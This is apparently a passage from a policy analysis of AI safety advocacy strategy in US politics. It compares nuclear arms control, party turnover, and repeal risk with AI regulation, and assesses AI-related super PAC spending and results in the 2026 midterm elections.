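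These votes fit Lee's theory, but Republicans had also changed their minds about treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention helps separate the two explanations. President George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, and Clinton asked the Senate to approve it. In 1997 every Democrat supported it, while Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor, even though a president from their own party had signed it. But in 2003 the Senate approved a nuclear treaty between President George W. Bush and Russia by 95 votes to 0. That treaty was only a few pages long and had no inspections of its own, so Republicans had to accept less than New START required. Meyer thinks that today one party's support for a nuclear policy would probably lead the other to oppose it, but that this was not always true.

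### Which of these lessons apply to AI?

Voters cannot judge the technical danger of AI for themselves, just as they could not with nuclear weapons. They rely on officials and experts, whose warnings carry more weight when people would not expect that person to give them. A former general who supports limits on AI may therefore persuade more senators than a longtime campaigner does. Opponents can find distinguished experts too, as the test-ban vote showed.

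China now plays the role in AI debates that the Soviet Union played in nuclear ones. Opponents of regulation say that an American slowdown would let China get ahead, much as Reagan said the freeze would leave the United States open to "nuclear blackmail". Forsberg answered by demanding the same of both countries. AI advocates can likewise ask both the United States and China to pause, but a testing law for American companies is one-sided, so they have to defend it as useful whatever China does.

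Any agreement between rivals also needs verification. Forsberg argued that countries could check a freeze with their existing monitoring methods, such as satellites, and the INF Treaty added on-site inspectors, who could count missiles and watch workers destroy them. Large data centers are also visible, but the same computers can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers, and a thief can copy a finished model. Doubts about verification helped defeat the test ban, so research on how to monitor AI training could matter politically as well as technically. Like Nunn–Lugar, funding for this research would address a security problem without regulating any company.

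The largest difference between nuclear arms control and AI regulation is who owns the technology. American nuclear weapons belong to the federal government, so Reagan could give up a class of missiles without telling any private company what it could sell. AI companies develop their models with private money for their own customers, so limits on AI raise the parties' old dispute about regulating business, which arms control mostly avoided. A president can also negotiate a treaty before Congress is involved, but an AI treaty with China would probably need an American law to make companies obey it.

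Defense contractors lobbied for new weapons, and members of Congress protected the jobs those companies provided. But a government that cancels one missile can buy something else from the same companies, as Obama's $85 billion promise suggests. A pause would restrict AI companies' main business, and they and their investors can fight it through super PACs. Some of the companies' leaders have asked for more oversight, though, so a Republican president could sign a testing law with part of the industry's support.

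## What happens to a law or an alliance when power changes hands?

If one party passes an AI law, the other will probably return to power while the law is still in force. At least one of the House, the Senate and the presidency changed parties in 14 of the 18 national elections from 1992 to 2026. The 2012 election is the only one since 2006 in which none of the three changed parties.

### How often one party controls everything

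The table's counts of these changes come from the U.S. Senate's seat records and the House's *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*.

| Institution | Elections, 1992–2026 | Elections that changed the party in control |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency | 9 | 6 |
| House | 18 | 6 |
| Senate | 18 | 7 |

The Senate also changed hands without an election in June 2001, when Senator James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party.

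One party held the presidency and both chambers throughout only seven of the 17 Congresses that began between 1993 and 2025, Republicans in four and Democrats in three. Voters ended each period of unified control at a midterm election, and all but one lasted two years.

Enough control to pass most laws, which also takes 60 senators, was much rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Party Ratios* (2015) puts the Democrats' share of the Senate at 60% in the Congress of 2009–11, but they had all 60 votes for only about half a year. Before then, no party had reached 60 since the late 1970s.

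A wave election, in which one party gains seats almost everywhere, may not be enough either. *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) used the term for the Democrats' win in November 2026. Later counts raised their Senate total from 53 seats to 56, and *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) reported an estimate of 259 House seats. On these figures, Democrats still need four Republican senators to close debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Philip Wallach, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told Newsweek that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable.

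Democrats could also end the filibuster, and the 60-vote requirement with it. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) found the party divided in December. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counted five approaches under discussion and noted that Trump's veto could make any of them ineffective until 2029. For safety advocates who hope for this change, the drawback is that it would also let a later Republican majority repeal an AI law without 60 votes.

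A law passed by one party usually has a few years before the other party can repeal it. Leaving aside a few months in 2001, Democrats gained control of the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1993, Republicans in 2003, Democrats in 2009, Republicans in 2017, Democrats in 2021 and Republicans in 2025. The gaps were ten, six, eight, four and four years. If Democrats won all three in 2028 and passed an AI law the next year, Republicans could not control all three until January 2033 at the earliest.

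### What one president orders, the next can cancel

A president who can't get a law through Congress can still issue an order, but the next president can cancel it. A clear example is the Mexico City policy, which President Reagan announced in 1984 at a conference there. It originally required foreign organizations that received American family planning money to promise not to perform or promote abortion, even with money from other sources.

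Since then, each time the presidency has changed parties, the new president has reversed his predecessor's decision on the policy. Clinton canceled it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama canceled it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden canceled it in 2021 and Trump restored it again in 2025. According to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated February 2026), from the health research organization KFF, the policy has applied in 23 of the past 42 years.

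Congress has had many chances to settle the matter and never has. It wrote a modified version of the policy into law once, for a single year at the end of Clinton's presidency, as part of a deal to pay American debts to the United Nations. Clinton could waive part of it. Every attempt to abolish the policy by law has failed.

Trump also expanded the policy in each of his terms. In its early years it covered family planning aid of roughly $300 million to $600 million a year. In 2017 Trump extended it to most global health aid, covering $7.3 billion. The version his administration released in January 2026 covers most non-military foreign aid, up to $39.8 billion by KFF's estimate, and adds restrictions on diversity programs and on what the administration calls "gender ideology". If a group wins a policy by presidential order, the other party may later reverse it and bring back a broader version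 of its own policy.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In his first term, he withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty, less than three years after it was reached. An order that lasts one presidential term can still be worth having if the danger it addresses falls within that term. But a company that expects the next president to cancel a testing rule has a reason to delay compliance and challenge the rule in court.

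### Which laws survive

Laws are harder to undo than executive orders. In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. They found that many ended, contrary to the usual view that government programs last forever, and that a program was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from the one that created it. These programs mostly spend money, so the results apply most directly to something like the government's AI testing center. A rule that companies must test their models costs the government little, so Congress has less occasion to reconsider it every year.

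Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, studied repeals of major laws. No official list of repeals exists, so they compiled their own for 1877 to 2012 from old newspapers and reference books. They then estimated how long laws last using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment.

In their results, the strength of the repealing party mattered more than the votes the law originally won. Repeals came in bursts, when the majority party was united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. These two conditions reinforced each other. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995, after decades in which Democrats had usually controlled Congress, a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. For a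 majority that had already held both chambers for ten years, greater unity made no difference. Repeals of major laws are uncommon, so even a tripled probability can still be small.

Both conditions matter for AI. Roll Call's count of party-line votes suggests that today's parties are very united. But control now changes so often that neither party is out of power for long, which removes part of the pressure behind the burst of repeals after 1994. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that repeals were less likely when the House and Senate were far apart, and more likely for tax laws and wartime laws.

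The Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, shows how much of a one-party law can last. Ragusa and Birkhead point out in *Congress in Reverse* that Republicans spent six years promising to repeal it and held more than fifty symbolic votes. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016 and still failed to repeal most of it. The House passed a repeal bill in May 2017 by 217 to 213, but the Senate's last attempt failed in July by 49 to 51, with three Republicans opposed.

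Opponents did remove pieces of the Affordable Care Act. In December 2017 Congress cut the penalty for having no insurance to zero, and in 2019 it repealed a tax on expensive employer health plans that had never taken effect. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost provisions the law's "ghosts" and argues that without them it is far more modest than the version Obama signed. Scheffler traces the losses partly to tradeoffs between getting a law enacted and making it last. For example, delaying the tax on employer plans made it easier to vote for in 2010 but gave opponents nearly ten years to repeal it.

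Millions of people had gained insurance under the Affordable Care Act by 2017, and senators heard from them during the repeal debate. An AI testing law would have no similar group to defend it, because nobody can identify the people who would have died in an accident that testing prevented. The costs would fall on a few companies with good lobbyists. Some groups might still defend the law, including the firms paid to do the testing and companies that have already complied and don't want competitors to avoid the expense. Advocates could strengthen this defense by asking for early start dates, so that inspectors are at work before the next election.

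How well a law survives a change of power also depends on how much detail Congress writes into it. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent agency regulation by simple majority if the president signs the resolution. Republicans used it in early 2017 to cancel 14 regulations from the end of Obama's presidency. If an AI law left an agency to define the required tests, and the agency finished in the last months of a president's term, the next Congress could cancel the definitions without 60 votes in the Senate. Tests written into the law itself would be safer from repeal, but they would go out of date as models changed. An unfriendly administration can also weaken a law without repealing it, as Trump's did when it canceled grants under the 2022 gun law.

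### Why voters tend to turn against the governing party's policies

Public opinion can shift against a policy simply because the policy succeeded. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, explained how in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). Someone in a cold room turns the heat up and, once the room is warm enough, stops asking for more. In Wlezien's model, voters treat government in the same way. Their demand for change, *R*, is the difference between the amount of policy they want, *P\**, and the amount they have, *P*:

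R = P\* − P

Suppose voters want AI regulation with a strictness of 6 out of 10, and current law is at 2. Then *R* is 4, and they tell pollsters they want more regulation. If Congress passes a law with a strictness of 7, *R* becomes −1, and the same voters, who still want a 6, say that regulation has gone a little too far.

Wlezien tested the idea by comparing federal spending with polls that asked whether the government was spending too much or too little. When defense spending rose, public support for further increases fell. For social programs, people seemed to respond to total spending rather than to each program separately. Gallup's immigration polls show a similar pattern. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration was 28% in 2020 under Trump, rose to 55% in 2024 under Biden, and fell to 30% in mid-2025, a few months after Trump returned to office. Border crossings and news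 coverage also changed over those years, so the change of president was not the only cause.

If the model applies to AI, the large majorities who told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted more regulation were partly reacting to how little there was. If a party passed a strict law, public support for going further would shrink, perhaps just before a midterm election. Voters annoyed with the governing party's other policies might also turn against its AI rules. Even so, they would not necessarily support repeal, since a voter who thinks the rules are strict enough may be happy to keep them. The model also applies only if voters notice what the government has done, and many would not notice a rule on testing unreleased AI models.

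The same mechanism works against a government that deregulates. Trump's refusal to regulate AI may have increased the public demand for regulation that Democrats benefited from in 2026, and a Democratic president who regulated AI would reduce that demand. Advocates therefore have good reason to prepare a bill before a sympathetic party takes office, because public pressure is likely to be strongest at the start of its term.

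### How parties talk about AI once they govern

A party may also become less enthusiastic once it takes office. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, from January 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 19,411 mentioned AI or automation. A language model picked out the 5,317 that dealt with work and recorded whether each described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted the government to do. The model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

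Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favor investment and adoption, while opposition parties were more likely to present it as a threat and to favor regulation. These differences remained after they accounted for party type, country and year. They suggest that governments have to answer for economic growth and want to look competent in handling new technology, while opposition parties can concentrate on the dangers.

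A party's ideology made a larger difference to how it talked about AI than being in government did. Among speeches that took a clear view of AI, about nine in ten by radical-left parties described it as a threat to work, while 80 to 86% of those by center-right and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally. Across the 33 parliaments, investment and adoption made up 55.2% of the proposed responses, and regulation or restriction made up 21.8%.

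The study is limited as evidence for safety advocates. It covers speeches about work, not laws, and a party that welcomes AI in offices might still want inspections of the most advanced models. Chueri and Törnberg also compared different parties, rather than the same parties before and after they won power, so they do not claim that taking office causes the change.

But individual cases fit the pattern. Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, won the election, and more than two years later was still arguing about how far its rules should go. Gavin Newsom, who as governor was responsible for California's economy, vetoed SB 1047, though he later signed other safety bills. American Democrats won't hold the presidency until 2029 at the earliest, so their statements in 2026 show what they think when someone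 else has to answer for the economy. A group that allies with them now would do well to get specific commitments, such as sponsorship of a particular bill, while they have no president of their own to defend.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how the ease of passing a law trades off against the ease of losing it. Let *p* be the chance that an AI testing law is in force at the end of one two-year Congress. If the law exists, the next Congress repeals it with probability *r*. If it doesn't, the next Congress passes it with probability *q*. The chance that it is in force after that Congress is

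p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a group allies with a party that has workable control half the time and passes the law in 40% of the Congresses when it has control, so *q* is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. When the party lacks control, opponents have an even chance of repealing the law, so *r* is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose two-party engagement has only a 0.15 chance of passing the law in any Congress, but each Congress has only a 0.05 chance of repealing it. No law exists at the start.

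| Chance the law is in force after | 1st Congress | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Two-party engagement | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Alliance, no workable control in the first Congress | 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Two-party engagement, no law possible in the first Congress | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

With these inputs, alliance is better for the first four years, the two strategies are equal after six, and two-party engagement is better after that. In the long run, the chances would settle at *q*/(*q* + *r*), which is 44% for alliance and 75% for two-party engagement. An advocate who expects the worst danger within four years should prefer alliance, and one who expects it in the 2040s should prefer two-party engagement.

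The conclusion changes if the comparison starts with the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats can't override Trump's veto alone, so the alliance starts at zero. If Trump would sign a bill with sponsors in both parties, two-party engagement is ahead in every Congress. If he would veto that bill too, both strategies start at zero, and alliance leads until the two are equal in the fourth Congress, which ends in January 2035. Whether Trump would sign a bipartisan testing law matters more here than small differences in the other numbers.

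The assumption about control is probably too generous to the alliance. Each party held the presidency and both chambers in only three or four of the 17 Congresses since 1993. If each party had control a fifth of the time, and the opposing party could repeal the law only when it had control, *q* would be 0.08 and *r* would be 0.10. The alliance's chances of having a law after two, four, six and eight years would then be 0.08, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.24, each lower than with two-party engagement. In a state that one party always governs, an alliance with that party would do better. With a 40% chance of passage in each two-year period and no risk of repeal, the chance of having a law would reach 87% after eight years.

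The calculation also treats the two laws as equally good. If a compromise bill prevented only two-thirds as much harm as a one-party bill, alliance would be better through all four Congresses, and two-party engagement would be only slightly better in the very long run.

The chances of passage are the least certain inputs. Congress has never passed a general AI safety law under either strategy, so there is no record to estimate them from. The evidence on repeal rates is somewhat better. Research on repeals and the survival of most of the Affordable Care Act both suggest that a 25% chance of repeal in every Congress is too high for a law that takes 60 Senate votes to undo. A lower rate would help the alliance. At a 10% repeal rate, with the other original inputs unchanged, its chances over the four Congresses would be 20%, 34%, 44% and 51%, ahead of two-party engagement in each.

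A law passed by one party would be fairly safe until the other party next won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, which has taken at least four years since 1993. Most of the risk of repeal would come then. This timing favors an alliance if the law is needed mainly in its first few years, but counts against one if the law has to work for decades.

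## What happened when both strategies were tried in the 2026 midterm elections?

November 2026 was the first general election in which groups with different plans for AI policy spent millions of dollars on congressional candidates. One safety network supported candidates in both parties. Two other groups attacked politicians they considered too close to the AI industry, nearly all of them Republicans. The industry's network also supported candidates in both parties. The results allow only a rough comparison of two-party engagement and partisan alliance, because each group picked its own races and 2026 was a wave election. They are not evidence for or against strict nonpartisanship, because strictly nonpartisan groups took no part.

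### The groups and their plans

*The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) gives the fullest account of the groups and their races. Kate Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive organization, and the guide uses its own labels, such as "Tech Right" and "AI Populists". Its results come from federal filings and the Associated Press's race calls, so readers can check them even if they disagree with the labels.

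Public First worked through three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supported Republicans, and a third could support either, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, had received $20 million of its reported $80 million from Anthropic by the end of June, and Gage puts Anthropic's gifts at $40 million by November. Anthropic required that its money not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) in The Intercept, a left-leaning news site. The super PACs therefore needed other donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic's gifts may still have helped the super PACs indirectly by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

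Tomorrow Together, the Democratic organization, attacked six Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC whose donors include AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors, wants to make taking the AI industry's money embarrassing for any candidate. In October it announced that it would oppose both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Although it did not plan to target only one party, four of its five general election targets were Republicans and the other was a Democrat.

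Leading the Future, on the other side, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By July the group had given $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

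The industry's advertisements often appealed to party loyalty. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having fought "MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another advertisement called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". A candidate's win with this kind of help is poor evidence that voters like the donors' AI policy.

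### How much money did they spend?

Published spending totals range from about $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. The largest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), combines AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. Molly White, a critic of both industries, puts crypto's spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar figure, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, taken from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

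Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by Transformer, which adds up the independent spending that AI-focused super PACs had reported by November 6. The $7 million difference is probably because the two trackers include different committees. Both totals may rise, because committees had until December 3 to report on the final weeks of the campaign.

AI donors gave more than the federal spending totals show. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, to super PACs and groups that hide their donors (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Some of that money went unspent, since Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Some went to state contests, which the federal totals leave out. By mid-August,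 AI super PACs had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

Gage attributes $27.9 million of the $72.3 million to the industry's side and a combined $44.4 million to the safety groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. Supporters of regulation therefore outspent their opponents in federal races. AI money was still only about 2% of outside spending in decided House and Senate contests, including primaries. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses filings up to November 13, puts that total at about $4 billion.

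### The New York primary

The most expensive fight came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to take the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and former engineer at the data company Palantir, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures.

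Bores lost by about 5,000 votes to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, finished behind them.

Estimates of AI groups' spending on this race also differ. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks in campaign records, 42% of what they spent in that year's primaries. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, gave a total of more than $23 million. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that the two sides spent $27 million, and The Information put spending by all AI-affiliated groups at nearly $30 million. The higher figures probably include smaller committees such as Dream NYC, which was funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

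Leading the Future defeated its target but gained little in policy. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the same AI law and also campaigned on AI safety, so $8.1 million helped replace one supporter of regulation with another. Public First lost its largest bet, but Lasher shares many of its policy goals.

Some advocates think the industry's attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which supports AI regulation, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future joined the race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin credits the backlash for the close finish. But Bores was little known, so the $15 million spent to support him could also have raised his support, and nobody can separate the two effects. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, Rogelberg reported. By these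 figures, about $18 million went to opposing Bores or backing Lasher and $15 million went to supporting Bores, so the AI networks' money alone can't explain the result.

In his victory speech, Lasher rebuked both AI companies, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. Public First had just spent $15 million trying to elect someone else, and it will now have to ask him for votes. Lasher and Public First agree on much of the policy, which should make this easier, but a new member who has publicly scorned AI money has a reason to keep AI donors at a distance.

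The primary may also have affected candidates elsewhere. Molly White told NPR that such spending shows other politicians what could happen to them if they support or oppose the industry, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill could learn from Bores's race that doing so might attract $8 million in attacks, or that a sponsor can nearly win despite them.

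The race is almost useless as a test of party strategy, though, because it took place within one party and the two leading candidates agreed about AI regulation.

Both networks did better in other primaries. By July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. White's complaint about crypto's boasts applies here too. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, so a high success rate may show only that a group backed likely winners.

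Utah produced a more interesting primary-season result for two-party engagement. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a June race for the state Senate after months of public defiance over AI safety. This is only one state race, but it shows that a Republican can take such a stand and still win.

### The general election results

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, for a total of about 259, and ended up with 56 in the Senate. The table shows how the candidates in Gage's account did. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future had most of its wins.

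| Group | What it did | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Supported | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | Supported | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Supported | None | 0 of 3 won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed | None | 6 of 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed | 1 of 1 lost | 4 of 4 lost |

The Democrats who won with Public First's support were Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, and no Republican had a realistic chance of taking that seat. The Republicans who lost with Public First's support were Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Public First also supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, but it can take little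 credit because crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn.

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina's Senate race, where its committees spent $4.8 million according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the filings Gage used, on the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Alliance for a Better Future, another pro-AI group, spent smaller sums on three Republican Senate candidates, including Mike Rogers of Michigan, who had said in September that AI development must slow down, and Susan Collins of Maine. Collins had long worked with Democrats on compromises such as the 2022 reform of the electoral count. Her defeat removed one of the Republican senators whom advocates pursuing a two-party strategy would most naturally approach.

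Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The total is 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and the other was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

The groups in the table supported or opposed 18 Republicans, 17 of whom lost, and six Democrats, five of whom won. Support from a safety group rather than an industry group made almost no difference. In Florida's 25th District, the groups reversed their usual sides, with Public First supporting the Republican, Singer, and Leading the Future supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, but that is little evidence that Florida voters wanted weaker AI rules.

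### Why the wave makes the comparison weak

In a Democratic wave election, a group that opposes Republicans will have an excellent record even if its advertisements persuade nobody. PaidForPolitics measured the share of each group's general election spending that went to supporting winners or attacking losers. That share was 4% for the main Republican House committee and 3% for the main Republican Senate committee, compared with 91% and 100% for their Democratic counterparts.

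Groups with no interest in AI did just as well. Everytown's campaign committee, which supports gun control, spent $34.7 million in 11 races and was on the winning side in all of them. The League of Conservation Voters' committee spent $44.5 million in 37 races, 97% of it on the winning side. A perfect record against Republicans was close to normal in 2026. If each of the nine Republican targets had a 91% chance of losing without any AI advertising, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 43% of the time. In practice it would happen more often, because a wave moves many races together.

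The same baseline makes Public First's Republican arm look less bad. One win in five is a poor result, but the Republican Party's own committees, which had far more money and experience, achieved almost nothing with their spending. Gage writes that the bet on Republicans who distrust large technology companies "did not pay off this year". Most of these Republicans did lose, but the results don't show that voters rejected them over AI.

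Husted's defeat illustrates how little one group's money could matter. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, and Brown won anyway. Tomorrow Together's budget for the whole campaign was about a tenth of that. Its attacks may have helped Brown, but so did other things that hurt Republicans that year.

A swing to the Democrats could explain all 11 results except Gomez's loss, since he was a Democrat in a heavily Democratic city. This makes his loss the most interesting result for Guardrails Alliance, but an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

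The networks also spent little on the races where money might have changed the result. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was and shifted its spending to safe seats. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

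### Did voters choose on AI?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't show that AI decided the election, because a voter can name many major factors, and AI ranks well below the cost of living in other evidence.

A few weeks earlier, only 3% of voters in another NBC poll had called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In the exit poll, voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, in the conservative Washington Examiner). Economic frustration had helped Trump win in 2024, but CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad, or who felt worse off than two years earlier,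 voted for Democrats in 2026.

The 56% figure also combines different worries. Reason says the question was about "AI data centers", while Gage says it was about AI and data centers. Either way, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of advanced AI could give the same answer. Reason says the main concern with data centers was higher electricity prices, so much of the 56% probably has little to do with the risks that safety groups work on.

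The industry lost almost every direct vote on data centers. Local ballots in ten states carried 41 measures, most of them for bans, moratoriums or zoning limits, and almost 20 were in Ohio. Opponents of data centers won 40, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two industry wins, perhaps because some results were still coming in. These places were not representative of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. Even so, the result is striking for a cause that had hardly existed in politics a year before.

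Opposition to data centers did not reliably move votes between the parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters who opposed a data center in their community supported Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A ballot measure let them act on the issue without leaving their party, as abortion-rights measures had.

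Sources disagree about how much the issue helped Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Hart Research conducted the poll, and Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, published it. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), published in Time, concluded that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win.

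Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors building data centers, cited an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It attributed this to Republican candidates also turning against data centers, so that the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have been more likely to use the subject, which would make the advertisements look harmful even if they won votes.

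### What a fairer test would need

The comparison should start with an estimate of how each district would have voted without the groups' involvement. An analyst could base this on the district's 2024 presidential vote, adjusted for the national swing since then, whether an incumbent was running and how much the two parties spent. The comparison should then measure how far each candidate finished above or below that estimate.

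Take a hypothetical district that Trump won by 10 points. If the country has since moved 14 points toward the Democrats, a typical Republican should lose there by 4. A Republican with Public First's support who lost by only 1 did 3 points better than expected, even though the race would appear as a defeat in the table above. If Tomorrow Together attacked a Republican who then lost by 4, the group would count a success, but the attacks made no visible difference. The same calculation is possible for every real race once final vote counts are in.

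Even 10 or 20 races would be too few for a firm answer. Candidates often finish several points away from any forecast because of scandals, local disputes or luck. If the typical miss is 5 points, the average for nine targets is uncertain by about 1.7 points, which may be more than any effect the advertisements had. Public First's Brad Carson said in the summer that the network planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. Results from that many would be more informative, as long as the analyst included safe seats and failures as well as the well-known contests.

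Groups would still be choosing whom to help, and if they prefer candidates who are already gaining support, those candidates will beat expectations whether or not the money helps. A group could deal with this by listing suitable candidates, supporting a random half and comparing the two halves, but few donors would accept that in an election they want to win. A cheaper version is to send advertisements to randomly chosen households within a district, then survey voters who were sent them and voters who weren't.

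To learn whether two-party engagement wins the cause reliable supporters in Congress, researchers would have to compare members whom Public First supported with similar members it did not support, after January 2027. Even a good test of votes would not show this. Of the Republicans in the table whom Public First supported, only Ricketts will be in Congress then.

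## Can different groups work with different parties at the same time?

Different AI safety groups can use different strategies. A charity can brief both parties while one campaign group builds support among Republicans and another does the same among Democrats. This already happens on a small scale. The Center for AI Safety endorses nobody, and Public First runs a separate super PAC for each party. Advocates disagree about whether the movement needs many more such groups, and politicians may not believe the groups are independent of one another.

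### The case for many separate groups

Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that only a handful of organizations were ready to spend the AI employees' new money, and that most of them were committed to similar tactics. He wanted "an AI safety PAC in every backyard".

Part of Leicht's argument is that different politicians will listen to different groups. A conservative presidential candidate might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the technology industry might support narrow rules for the most advanced models but avoid the usual pro-regulation groups. A left-wing populist would want nothing to do with groups tied to AI companies. If a bill needs 60 senators, politicians of all these kinds must be able to defend it to their own voters, and Leicht doubts that one organization could help them all.

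He also argues that concentrated spending attracts counterspending. When safety money flows through a few linked groups, opponents can easily identify it, raise funds against it and run advertisements about it. Once the effort has become controversial, they can cancel its effect with a smaller sum. Two rival networks also tend to spend in the same races, since each wants to deny the other a victory.

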